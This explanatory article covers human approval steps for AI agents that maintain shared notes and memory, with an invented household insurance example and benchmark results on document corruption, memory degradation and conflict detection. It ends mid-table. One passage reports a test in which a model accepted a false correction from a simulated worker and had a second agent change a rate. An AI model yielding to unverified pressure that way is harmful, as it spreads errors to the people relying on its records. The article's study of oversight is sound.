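# Human approval steps for AI agents: using deliberate friction to stop errors from compounding

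## What is a manual merge or sync step in a context that AI maintains?

A manual merge or sync step requires a person to act, such as by approving an edit or pressing a button, before an AI agent's change to a set of notes reaches anyone else. Programmers have long handled changes to shared code this way. The same step now appears in households and offices, because agents there write many of the notes, rules and records that they later act on. Some people who run such systems keep the step on purpose, while others see it as a chore that software should take over.

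### Why agents keep notes

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files or send messages. *The Coming Loop*, a 2026 essay on programming with agents, describes the cycle inside one: a language model calls a tool, takes in the result, and repeats this until it produces an answer. The model works only from the text in its context window, which is limited in size and does not carry over between sessions. Anthropic tells users of its agent Claude Code that each session starts with a fresh window. An agent that sorted out an electricity contract on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday unless a file contains one.

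Claude Code loads two kinds of files at the start of every conversation. The user writes files of standing instructions, and the agent writes files that Anthropic calls auto memory, which record the user's corrections and preferences, deadlines, and where to find things. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions. A message such as "Saved 2 memories" appears as the agent writes, and the user can open, edit or delete the files at any time, but can check a new memory only after the agent has saved it.

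A much more ambitious version of the idea spread in 2026, when AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *LLM Wiki* described a personal knowledge base in which a language model (LLM) writes nearly everything and the user rarely writes. The user collects source documents, which the model never alters. The model builds a folder of linked pages from them, following a file of conventions that it and the user work out together. When a new source comes in, the model summarises it and revises every relevant page, perhaps 10 to 15. Good answers to the user's questions can be added to the folder as new pages. The model then answers later questions partly from its own earlier summaries, and when the user asks for a health check of the folder, the same model looks for contradictions and stale claims.

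Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries and check the updates, though he says others could add many at once with less supervision. For a team's wiki, he suggests "possibly" having people review the updates.

That sort of reading gets hard to keep up as a wiki grows. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton reports that his wiki had more than 1,440 pages a little over a month after he started, and that its page on Meta ran to more than 12,000 words. A script files the articles he saves each morning. Newton does his checking later, opening the original sources before he says anything in print or on a podcast to make sure that the AI did not invent the wiki's version. That suits a reporter who can easily open the sources, but it helps much less in a household where another agent may act on a page before any person has looked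 at it.

In an invented household, Ana and Tom each have an agent, and both agents read and add to about 40 shared notes on bills, appliances, insurance, school dates and the like. Ana's agent misreads a letter from the insurer and records that the home insurance renews automatically. In fact, the cover ends unless Ana or Tom renews the policy.

### Copies, merges and syncs

The 40 notes are the household's *shared context*, meaning the notes, rules and records that several people and their agents read and add to. Many people keep such notes in git, a program that stores every version of a set of files. Each person or agent then has a *working copy*, which they can change without affecting anyone else's.

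Ana's agent writes its line about the insurance into Ana's working copy. The line is then a *proposal*, a change that an agent has drafted but that isn't yet in the shared context. To *merge* is to combine changes from working copies into the shared context, and to *sync* is to bring a working copy up to date with it. An error in Ana's line can reach Tom's agent only after the line is merged and Tom's copy is then synced, so a person can check the change at either step.

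*Divergence* is any difference between copies, whichever of them is right, while *drift* is the gradual movement of a record away from what is true or intended. Automatic syncing removes divergence, but it doesn't correct drift and can spread it. Between the agent's edit and the merge, Ana's copy diverges from Tom's, and that difference is the only visible sign that something has changed. Once the line has merged and Tom's copy has synced, the divergence is gone and the mistake is in every copy, where later entries can build on it.

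In *COLLAB.md*, Jim Christian describes working this way with a friend, Maya, while they were rebuilding her website, each using an agent. At first they sent each other files over WhatsApp and pasted the other's changes into their own copies by hand. Then they moved to a shared git repository, where each fetches the latest version before starting work and uploads changes afterwards. Maya had never used GitHub, which hosted the repository, so Christian wrote setup instructions for her agent to follow. A file in the repository lists recent changes, points the other person should note, and work in progress that nobody else should touch.

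Christian could have had software add entries to that file after each change, but he updates it by hand because doing so "forces a moment of reflection" about what the other person needs to know. This is *deliberate friction*, meaning effort or delay that someone keeps or adds on purpose so that a person pays attention. He also expects that the two of them will one day edit the same section between syncs, and that someone will then have to choose between the versions because git can't combine them by itself. This had not happened when he wrote, and he doubts that the arrangement would work for more than two people without more structure.

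### Gates on actions and gates on records

A *gate* is a point where work stops until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Most people who have used an agent have seen gates on outward actions, where the agent asks before it sends an email, pays a bill or deletes a file. A less familiar kind is a gate on a record, where the agent asks before it changes something that it or another agent will later rely on.

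Some systems require approval for certain actions but for few changes to the stored context. In *I Open-Sourced the AI That Runs My Household*, Hector Flores describes 17 agents that run his family's tasks, meals, budget and appointments under a shared set of rules, the first of which is "Act first, report after." The agents must ask before making purchases above $200, making medical decisions, sending emails on someone's behalf, or deleting any data. They log expenses, create bills and add calendar entries without asking, and a small program automatically saves each change to the family's data in git and uploads it. An agent can therefore add a false entry to the family's data without anyone approving it.

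Gates on actions can miss the harm from a wrong note when that harm is an omission. In the case of Ana and Tom's insurance, suppose that Tom's agent goes through the notes to set reminders for the coming year. It reads the incorrect note that the policy renews automatically, so it sets no reminder. A gate on outward actions has nothing to stop, because no email goes out and no payment comes up for approval. The last good chance to catch the error was when the line entered the record, while someone could still have checked it against the letter.

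An approval step is weaker for records than for actions such as sending an email, because the reviewer cannot see which decisions will later depend on a record. A reviewer can judge an email to the insurer by reading it, but a one-line note about renewal looks harmless even if later decisions will depend on it.

A second distinction is when the person comes in. In *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, chiefmartec defines a human as *in the loop* when the agent pauses and waits for a decision, and *on the loop* when the agent keeps running while a person monitors it and can intervene. A gate puts someone in the loop, while Flores, who gets reports after the event, is mostly on the loop. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list both as ways to achieve oversight, along with "human-in-command". Usage varies, though. Kief Morris, in *Humans and Agents in Software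 Engineering Loops* (2026), uses "on the loop" for people who build and manage the process that agents work in, rather than inspect everything it produces.

The same product can offer both automatic and manual merging. Anthropic sells a service for running agents whose stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Dreams*, accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. A cleaning process called dreaming reads the old memory and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganised version to a separate store. The original stays unchanged, so a person can read the new version before adopting or discarding it. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes "before they land". Only the review option is a gate, and the separate copy makes it workable because the agents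 can keep using the old memory while the new one waits.

### Where two people put the person

In *The Home Repo*, Paul Grimshaw, who builds software systems for a living, describes running his household's paperwork from a git repository for six months. He and his wife scan post into a shared folder, and flagged emails join the queue. When he has time for admin, he asks an AI agent to process the queue. The agent identifies each document, suggests where it belongs, files it and writes a summary. Grimshaw describes no separate approval before filing, but he starts each batch himself and talks with the agent as it works.

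This has been useful at least once. When an architect emailed him a contract to sign, he had the agent go through two years of correspondence and file a history of the project. The agent found the same contract, which he had signed six months earlier and forgotten.

The quarterly accounts follow a stricter process. Over several rounds of tax filing, Grimshaw and the agent developed a written procedure that assigns each step to one of them. The agent classifies bank statements, for example, while confirming a security prompt from the bank is left to "Paul's keyboard". The agent used to ask him the same questions every quarter, such as how much of the broadband bill counts as a business expense. After the second quarter, it suggested settling the recurring questions, so they worked through the edge cases and put the answers in a table. Broadband is 90% deductible, the home office share is 10%,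 and books are the only Amazon purchases that count. The agent now applies the table without asking, and a row is added for each new edge case once the two of them have resolved it.

Grimshaw is still involved, but he now decides the rule instead of each case, which is close to what Morris means by "on the loop". This greatly reduces the number of questions, but each row matters more than any single answer did, because a wrong percentage would go into every later return without another question.

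Duncan Davidson makes a more general case for the gate in *A Home for Personal Context* (O'Reilly, 2026), written after he had spent a year letting agents work on a folder of his notes. He admires Karpathy's wiki but notes that the model writes and rewrites almost all of it. Davidson writes most of his own notes, and he wants to know which thoughts are his, which an agent captured, and which they reached together. He therefore argues that an agent's observation should by default be a proposal he can accept, revise or reject, rather than an entry with the same standing as his own writing. A trusted agent "should earn" direct write access.

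Davidson also wants every item to keep its *provenance*, the record of where it came from, who or what wrote it, and when. He would grant the rights to read, propose, change and delete separately, so that an agent can suggest changes without being able to change or delete anything.

He allows a proposal to go to him "or a policy I control", so a rule could accept it without him. He does not explain how an agent earns its write access, and he says reviewing and reconciling proposals from several agents is part of the hard problem that remains. His own setup would not suit most homes. He writes that his family use agents every day but will never deal with a pile of text files in git.

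Jeremy Sasson's *Personal Agent OS* has a similar design. Agents for meal planning, golf coaching and other jobs each get part of a central set of files that he has reviewed. An agent that notices a lasting change sends a proposal to an inbox instead of editing the central files. Sasson came to see context as "a governance problem, not just a memory problem". All these are builders' accounts of their own systems, and none includes a count of the errors that the manual step stopped.

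### Safeguard or chore

The obvious reason to keep the step is to stop errors. A commenter on Karpathy's document asked how to keep a model's inventions from slowly becoming "ground truth" as it keeps rewriting the same pages. A reader can prevent this, but only if they actually compare each change with its source.

Someone might want a manual merge step even if agents made very few mistakes, because people who approve changes know roughly what their record contains. Grimshaw's repository includes instructions for his family on how to reach accounts and whom to contact if he is unexpectedly not around. His family would be reading those instructions when he, the only person who could have corrected them, is gone.

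Consent is another reason to make the sync manual. When Tom's copy syncs, his agent starts to act on things that Ana's agent wrote, and Tom may want a say in that. Claude Code has a similar approval step for instruction files. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a shared project's instructions pull in files from outside the project folder, the program lists them and asks the user's permission the first time. The stated reason is to protect users from files that other people add to a shared project.

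An approval step can also make a person answerable for a memory entry. Anthropic's memory stores keep a log, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promises that customers can tell which agent and session a memory came from, but identifying the writer does not make any person answerable for the entry. Singapore's framework, described in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, asks organisations to make people "meaningfully accountable" by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval.

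Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, and that language models fix this by reducing the work of upkeep to almost nothing. A manual step, however, brings some of that work back. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable AI memory, warns that systems which depend on people deliberately feeding them information impose a "usability tax that does not scale". The warning is about supplying information, but it also applies to approving it. People who face a long queue of requests may also stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. The report still recommends storing observations as candidate items, with provenance, so that people can inspect and correct them.

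One commenter on Karpathy's document uses timers to update about 7,500 notes and says they stay in sync without manual work. But his notes describe servers and other computer systems, so scripts can read the true state of those systems directly and rewrite the notes to match. Scripts can't do this for notes based on, say, a letter from an insurer. Newton's wiki, by contrast, needs "more or less constant maintenance" because pages grow too long and scripts break.

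Much of the disagreement is about what the human reviewer is there to do. Karpathy is surely right that a model can do bookkeeping, such as fixing links or updating an index, without tiring of it as a person would. But reviewers also have to judge whether the agent understood a letter correctly, and in practice the two kinds of work arrive mixed together. Karpathy estimates that one new document can touch 10 to 15 pages, so Ana might open her agent's proposal and find a dozen edits, nearly all of them correct links and summaries, with the line about automatic renewal somewhere in the middle.

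## How does one wrong entry lead to more?

Suppose Ana approves those dozen edits without noticing the line about automatic renewal. The household now has one false entry in about 40 notes. Ana and Tom could probably live with that if errors came one at a time and didn't spread, but their agents will keep reading the note, acting on it and rewriting the pages around it.

### Errors that arrive one at a time

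The simplest way to estimate the risk is to assume that each update independently has a probability p of introducing an error. The record then has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of still being correct after n updates. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its updates has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of making none in 100 updates. At three updates a day, Ana's and Tom's agents would reach 100 in about five weeks.

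A gate works by lowering p. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals they reject or correct. If Ana catches 80% of them, only 0.2% of updates put an error into the record, and the chance of a clean record after 100 updates rises to 82%. That chance is back down to 37% after 500 updates, so her review lets the household make five times as many updates for the same risk.

The expected number of errors after 100 updates is only one, even though the chance of having none is just 37%. One bad line in a few hundred is a lower error rate than most families have in their paper records.

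Agents read wrong entries back as premises for new ones, so the updates aren't independent, and one error makes later errors more likely. Agents that rewrite their notes can also destroy the evidence that would have exposed a mistake, which makes it harder to find as time passes.

### How the insurance error spreads

Last year Tom wrote a reminder in the notes to renew the home insurance by 31 March. In January, Ana's agent tidies the list of reminders, reads a note saying the policy renews automatically, and deletes Tom's reminder because it seems unnecessary. In February her agent drafts a budget and enters the premium as an automatic payment due in March. Tom's copy then syncs. When he asks his agent whether the insurance needs any attention before a holiday, his agent finds the note and a budget line that agrees with it, and tells him everything is in order.

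Each of these steps would be sensible if the note were true. Ana's agent derived the budget line from the note, so both rest on one reading of one letter, although the budget line looks like a second piece of evidence. Tom's agent could discover this only if the budget line recorded its source. Deleting Tom's reminder probably did more harm, because it was the only entry that conflicted with the error. A health check of the kind Karpathy recommends might have caught the conflict in early January, but by February the conflict was gone.

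Suppose each wrong entry leads, on average, to m more before someone corrects it. If m is below 1, the expected total, counting the original error, is 1/(1 − m) wrong entries, which is two when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Quick correction lowers m, and so does an agent that rechecks the letter instead of relying on the note.

Correcting the original line doesn't correct the entries that came from it. If Ana finds the letter in March and fixes the note, the budget still shows an automatic payment and the reminder is still missing. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests how well language models update every statement in a scientific manuscript that depends on a changed fact. The harder part of the test has 461 statements, in 89 manuscripts, that depend on the fact only implicitly or express it in different words. The best of five systems updated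 about 70% of them and the weakest about 15%. Unlike those statements, which are still in the manuscripts, Tom's deleted reminder has left nothing for an editor to find.

An error may also become harder to remove as more entries depend on it. In *Memory as Metabolism*, a design for personal wikis like Karpathy's, Miteski (2026) proposes "memory gravity", which protects an entry from deletion if many others refer to it, so that the later entries aren't orphaned. But the budget line would then help protect the false note. Miteski recognises this danger, which he calls entrenchment, and suggests suspending the most protected entries from time to time and rerunning the queries that used them. If the results don't get worse, the entry loses some of its protection. He reports no tests of the idea and leaves family and team wikis for later work. This might not help Ana and Tom much anyway, since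 "everything is in order" looks like a useful answer until someone needs to make a claim.

### What repeated editing does to documents

An agent can also damage a record without any false premise, just by editing it many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with the DELEGATE-52 benchmark. It covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation, and starts from real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

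Checking a long series of edits would normally require someone to write out the correct result of each. The researchers avoided this by using only edits that have an inverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the ledger it started from, so any loss of content is an error. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 interactions, and each round trip after the first starts from the ledger the previous one produced.

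The scores depend on content, not wording. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't lower it at all.

All 19 models lost content. After 20 interactions, they had lost about half of it on average, and the best three had lost about a quarter. The last column of the table gives the score each model would have reached if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

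| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Score after 20 at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |

The loss slowed down but didn't stop. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 ended just below 60. Constant compounding would have left it at about 5, so that assumption is too pessimistic.

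The average scores fell smoothly, but in single runs the models returned the document almost intact in many round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least 10 points account for about 80% of all the loss. With GPT 5.4, 14% of runs had such a drop in the first round trip. If the risk had stayed the same in every round trip, 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. Some documents and edits are probably much riskier than others, and the risky ones tend to fail early. Ten good edits to one page are therefore weak evidence about the next page.

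When weaker models made errors, they mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly kept it but changed it incorrectly. The second kind of error may be worse for a household, because Tom would notice if the insurance page disappeared but might not notice a changed date on it.

In an analysis of GPT 5.2, edits that restructure a whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting items into categories, went wrong more often than local changes to the text. Changing a phone number is therefore safer than combining the notes on home, car and travel insurance into one page. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Most of Ana and Tom's notes would be near the short end of that range, but Newton's 12,000-word page on Meta is longer than anything in the comparison.

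There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a household. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to rewrite every changed file in full, while an agent adding a line to a note can leave the rest untouched. In the one test with tools, GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, but the researchers had built only a basic harness, the software through which a model uses tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. Python code degraded by less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft. Models are also improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, which came 16 months later, scored 71.5.

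OpenAI has released newer models since then, but no DELEGATE-52 scores for them seem to be public. Another benchmark suggests that working on documents is still difficult. In *DocOps* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 0.138 and 0.671 depending on the setup, and its best result was barely above GPT-5.4's 0.662. Agents did worse when a task required tracking a document over more steps. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested recent agents on edits to Word files. Many still failed at single edits, and the strongest scored lower when a task combined several. Neither test repeats the long chain of round trips, so it is still unknown how much faster or slower the newest models lose content over 20 interactions.

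DELEGATE-52 only measures whether a model preserves what a document already contains. It doesn't test whether a model misreads letters or draws conclusions from an earlier mistake. A test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is closer to the insurance case. A simulated finance worker falsely claims that the approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88, and pastes in a line from a treasury feed as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol told a second agent to change the rate, the agent did, and every euro item in a 100-item check then had the wrong price. Harmful corrections of this kind appeared in about 35% of that model's runs.

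In that test, a person introduced the error. Tom could introduce one the same way, by telling his agent confidently enough that a correct renewal date was out of date.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

The results so far concern factual records, which can be checked against an outside source such as a letter or a treasury feed. Agents also draw lessons from their own past attempts and write them down as rules for doing a kind of task. These lessons have no outside source to check against, so an agent can test one only by using it.

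*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026, later revised) studies agents that keep condensing their experience into lessons. At first the lessons help. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate rose from 20% without memory to 64% with lessons from eight examples, but it was back at 20% with lessons from 128.

The rise and fall also occurs with stronger models. In one experiment, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory while working on ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

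| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |

GPT-5.5 ended below its score without memory, so it would have done better with no notes. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, so its notes still helped, though less than before. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that every model ended at or below its score without memory.

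In their best-known result, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without memory, then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, updating its lessons from the correct solutions each time. According to the body of the paper, its accuracy then fell to 54%. The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body elsewhere gives that rate as 46%, so the abstract has probably swapped the two. When the model instead drew its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, which suggests that the repeated updating caused the decline. In a larger check, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

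The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same material under different rules to find out which part of the updating lowered its accuracy. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons and 50.0% when it could only add new ones. It was 76.6% when the model wrote no lessons and kept only the raw records of past attempts.

Two more of Zhang and colleagues' variants cast doubt on their claim that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. When the model could only append lessons and couldn't see its earlier ones while writing, accuracy reached 70.0%. Hiding the old lessons added 20 points, while banning rewriting added 6.8. When the model could see and delete its old lessons but not edit them, accuracy was 64.0%. Much of the harm seems to come from bad lessons that the model can see when it writes the next ones, just as Ana's agent could see the note about renewal when it wrote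 the budget. Append-only storage, sometimes proposed as a remedy, would not fix that problem.

According to the paper, a correct lesson can also become wrong if the model groups together tasks that only look alike or drops the conditions under which the lesson holds. Ana's agent might learn that the boiler engineer needs two weeks' notice in winter. After a few rewrites, both agents could read in their notes that all tradespeople need two weeks' notice, and Tom's agent would then wait two weeks to get a burst pipe repaired.

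Deleting a wrong rule may not get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. A wrong rule shapes what the agent does, the agent records what it did, and later it draws a new rule from that record. Suppose Tom's agent has a rule that the school wants its forms by email, when the school wants them through its website. The agent emails forms for a term and logs each one. Tom then deletes the rule. The next time the agent looks through the log for useful patterns, it finds a dozen emailed forms and writes the rule again.

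Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep the records of what happened, write new guidance for each task, and then discard that guidance. They compared this with storing the guidance for later use. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the open model Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. A stronger open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, succeeded in 96.0% when discarding and 92.7% when storing. Discarding guidance also worked better on WebShop with both models. Because the gap on ALFWorld was much smaller for the stronger model, it is unclear how much a frontier model would gain.

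These scores show that stored guidance can do harm, but the evidence for the loop is weaker. The researchers flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error, because an agent may keep retrieving the same family of lessons for them. The paper states that this is an association and not a measure of how fast errors multiply, so it can't give a value for m.

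Another of their experiments tested deliberately wrong rules. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks and succeeded in 23% with no rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. The wrong rules did little immediate harm here, since the gap between 23% and 20% is about one task. The agent mostly missed the benefit of useful rules.

Screening lessons before they enter the store had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 assessed each new lesson first, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relies on stored lessons. But adding the approved lessons to the design that normally discards its guidance lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson can evidently pass a reasonable check and still hurt performance later on a task the check didn't cover.

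### What this means for a household's notes

A household keeps both facts, such as the renewal date, and lessons, such as "always get three quotes for building work". In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe several ways such notes go wrong. Their paper proposes a framework called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory) and has no experiments, but its categories are useful.

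*Semantic drift* happens when repeated summarising removes detail. In one example, a user who likes mildly spicy food becomes someone who "likes spicy food", then someone who loves very spicy food, and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. *Procedural drift* happens when an agent settles into a poor way of doing something, such as by saving a clumsy workaround as its normal method. *Goal drift* is a gradual move away from the original instructions. If most of the corrections in Ana's notes are about saving money, an agent she told to keep the family properly insured might end up looking for the cheapest policy.

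DELEGATE-52 comes closest to measuring semantic drift, and the experiments on learned lessons are relevant to procedural drift. None of them measures goal drift.

Lam and colleagues list false and outdated entries separately. Ana's line about renewal was false from the start, because her agent misread a letter. The record drifted afterwards, as the reminder disappeared and the budget changed to match. An entry can become outdated without anyone making a mistake, as when the school changes its term dates and a note that was right in June is wrong in September.

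The paper also includes a small theorem about drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after T updates can grow in proportion to T × ε. If the system repairs its notes from an unaltered log of the original observations every N updates, the total stays in proportion to N × ε, however long the system runs. The proof assumes that each repair works and leaves only a small, fixed error behind. ε must also cover the worst update, not the average one. In DELEGATE-52, a single round trip could destroy a tenth or even a third of a document. With an ε that large, the guarantee is of little use unless N is very small, and cost limits how often a person can check.

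The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to Ana and Tom, because their agents mostly add or change a line, while the benchmarks make models restructure whole documents or condense hundreds of attempts into rules. A wiki like Karpathy's is closer to the experiments than a list of appliances and bills is. The household's use also becomes more like the experiments when someone asks an agent to tidy up, merge pages or shorten the notes.

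A household may take longer than the test agents to discover an error. A failed puzzle or purchase affected the agents' scores straight away, yet they often couldn't keep their lessons reliable. The false note about insurance causes no failure until the cover has lapsed and something has gone wrong with the house, which might take years.

Households do have an advantage with facts, because they can usually check them against something outside the notes. They often need to, because a wrong entry and a genuine update can look exactly alike. Lam and colleagues point out that a system that rejects anything in conflict with its existing notes would also reject a user's new address. Likewise, if the insurer does switch the policy to automatic renewal next year, the correct new line will have the same words as this year's error. Ana can't tell which of the two she is looking at by comparing notes.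 She would have to read the insurer's letter, and the agent's proposal would have to point her to it.

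## How does a reviewed merge work, and where can it stop an error?

In a reviewed merge, an agent can draft a change to the shared notes, but only a person can approve it. The agent edits its working copy and submits a proposal, software compares the versions, a person accepts or rejects the change, and everyone else then syncs. Ana, Tom or their software could catch the false line about the insurance at several of these steps, but they could also miss it at all of them.

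### What the agent submits

Programmers already use simple versions of this procedure. In the version Mats Ljunggren describes in *Shared Context*, the agent ends each session by flagging anything the whole team might need. The programmer reviews the flagged material and saves it to a shared folder, colleagues review the change as they would review code, and the next person's agent reads it when a session starts.

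A flag alone gives Ana little to decide on. To check a proposal, she needs the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and its source. For the insurance, her agent might submit this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Old text | Home insurance: cover runs to 31 March. |
| New text | Home insurance: renews automatically on 31 March. |
| Reason | The insurer has written to confirm the renewal. |
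| Source | Insurer's letter of 18 December, in the scanned post |

The agent's reason doesn't help Ana check the new line, because it is based on the same misreading. She has to open the letter, or the agent has to quote the passage it relied on. Suppose the letter reads "Your policy is due for renewal on 31 March. Please contact us to continue your cover." With both sentences next to the new text, most people would see the problem. But an agent that had misread the letter might quote only the first sentence, so the proposal should also link to the whole letter.

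An agent can also submit its uncertainties for review. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a prototype for software projects that keeps several interpretations of a request, records what is uncertain, and makes a named person choose one interpretation before any work starts. Ana's agent could have offered "renews automatically" and "needs renewing" as two readings of "due for renewal". But an agent that misreads the letter without noticing the ambiguity would offer only one reading.

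### Comparing three versions

The shared context may have changed since Ana's agent copied it, so software has to work out how the proposal fits with the current version. Comparing the two versions isn't enough. If Ana's copy has a plumber's number ending in 41 and the shared one has a number ending in 67, either could be the correction. A *three-way merge* compares both with their common ancestor, the last version they had in common.

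| Common ancestor | Ana's copy | Shared context | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 41 | 67 | Takes 41, because only Ana's copy changed |
| 41 | 41 | 67 | Takes 67, because only the shared context changed |
| 20 | 41 | 67 | Stops and asks a person, because both changed |

In *Managing AI agent skills at scale*, Pant (2026) describes having two copies of a skill, a file of instructions that teaches an agent a task. The skill was a daily checklist, and over a week he had improved both copies, adding steps for connecting to Slack to one and reorganising the evening routine in the other. His installation script would warn him about the difference and then overwrite one copy with the other. He now keeps a small provenance file with each installed copy that identifies the version it came from, so that an agent can find that ancestor and combine the improvements. If the ancestor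 is missing, he advises keeping both copies and settling the differences explicitly instead of inventing one.

The comparison shows that only Ana's copy of the insurance line has changed, so the software merges the new text without a warning. Programmers call this a clean merge, but it means only that nobody else edited the same lines. If Tom had corrected the policy number on that line in the same week, the software would have stopped the merge, and somebody would have had to look at the two edits.

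### Conflicts that share no line

The new line conflicts in meaning with Tom's reminder to renew, but the reminder is in a different note. A text comparison can't detect the conflict because the two entries don't share a line.

Text merging catches some contradictions. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) stores what agents learn in git. When the researchers planted contradictory lessons in two agents' memories, git reported merge conflicts, whereas simply joining the memories kept both lessons without a warning. But git reports a conflict only when two edits touch the same or neighbouring lines, so it would miss the same contradiction if the lessons were in separate files.

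Other contradictions appear only after the merge. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) gives a programming example in which one agent writes code that relies on a function taking certain inputs while another agent changes those inputs. The merged program fails even though each agent's copy works on its own. In a household, Ana's agent might plan for Tom to collect the children on Thursdays, when he works from home, while Tom's agent records that his office day has moved to Thursday. Both notes would merge without being flagged as a conflict, leaving nobody to collect the children.

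That paper's solution is to put all the agents in one workspace and reject any edit by an agent that hasn't read the latest version of the files. The agent then rereads them and tries again. Ana and Tom could benefit from rejecting such edits too, but with a single workspace they would lose the separate copy where a proposal waits for a person to review it.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that agents need a way to merge based on meaning as well as text, because conventional tools overlook conflicts such as stale memories and different interpretations of what the user wants. The paper treats it as an open research question which of these conflicts software can resolve alone and which need outside judgement.

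A system that finds a conflict still needs a rule for handling it. *StateFuse* (2026) lists the options as overwriting one value, keeping both, explicitly retracting one, or letting the choice depend on the task. Its design keeps the full history and shows the conflict to whoever reads the memory. On a set of questions with conflicting facts, this design was no more accurate than simpler methods, partly because the expected answer was often the latest fact. Keeping the newest entry works when new entries are genuine updates, but Ana's false line is also the newest entry, so this rule would pick it over Tom's reminder.

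### Software that looks for conflicts in meaning

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests a tool for finding such conflicts before a change goes into a list of facts and preferences that guides an AI system. When the user types in new information, the tool finds related entries through a graph of the people, things and ideas that the entries mention. A language model, GPT-4o, then sorts those entries into direct conflicts, ambiguous cases and entries that don't conflict. The tool shows conflicts in red and ambiguous cases in pink, with a reason for each.

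In one example, the list describes a student investor, and the new information is that the student has bought cryptocurrency and wants more. The tool flagged an entry about liking Warren Buffett's investment strategies, because Buffett has called cryptocurrency "rat poison squared". The researchers hadn't known about this connection, and comparing the words in the two entries couldn't have revealed it.

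Vaithilingam and colleagues measured conflict detection on four small sets of 30 to 65 entries. Recall is the share of real conflicts that a tool flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real conflicts. The tool's recall was 1.6 times that of giving GPT-4o the whole list to classify, and 2.2 times that of an older method in which the model writes its edits directly. However, the whole-list method's precision was 1.6 times the tool's. The researchers accepted the extra false alarms because people in their pilot studies regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic and a false alarm as something to skim past. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results are weak evidence of how many conflicts a current model would miss.

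The user study may be less outdated. Twelve people each used both the tool and ChatGPT Canvas, OpenAI's document editor with a built-in chat, to add three new pieces of information to a list of 30 entries.

| Measure | Semantic Commit | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Average task time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| Average edits per task | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Edits the participant started one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
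| Participants who ran out of time on a sub-task | 5 | 4 |

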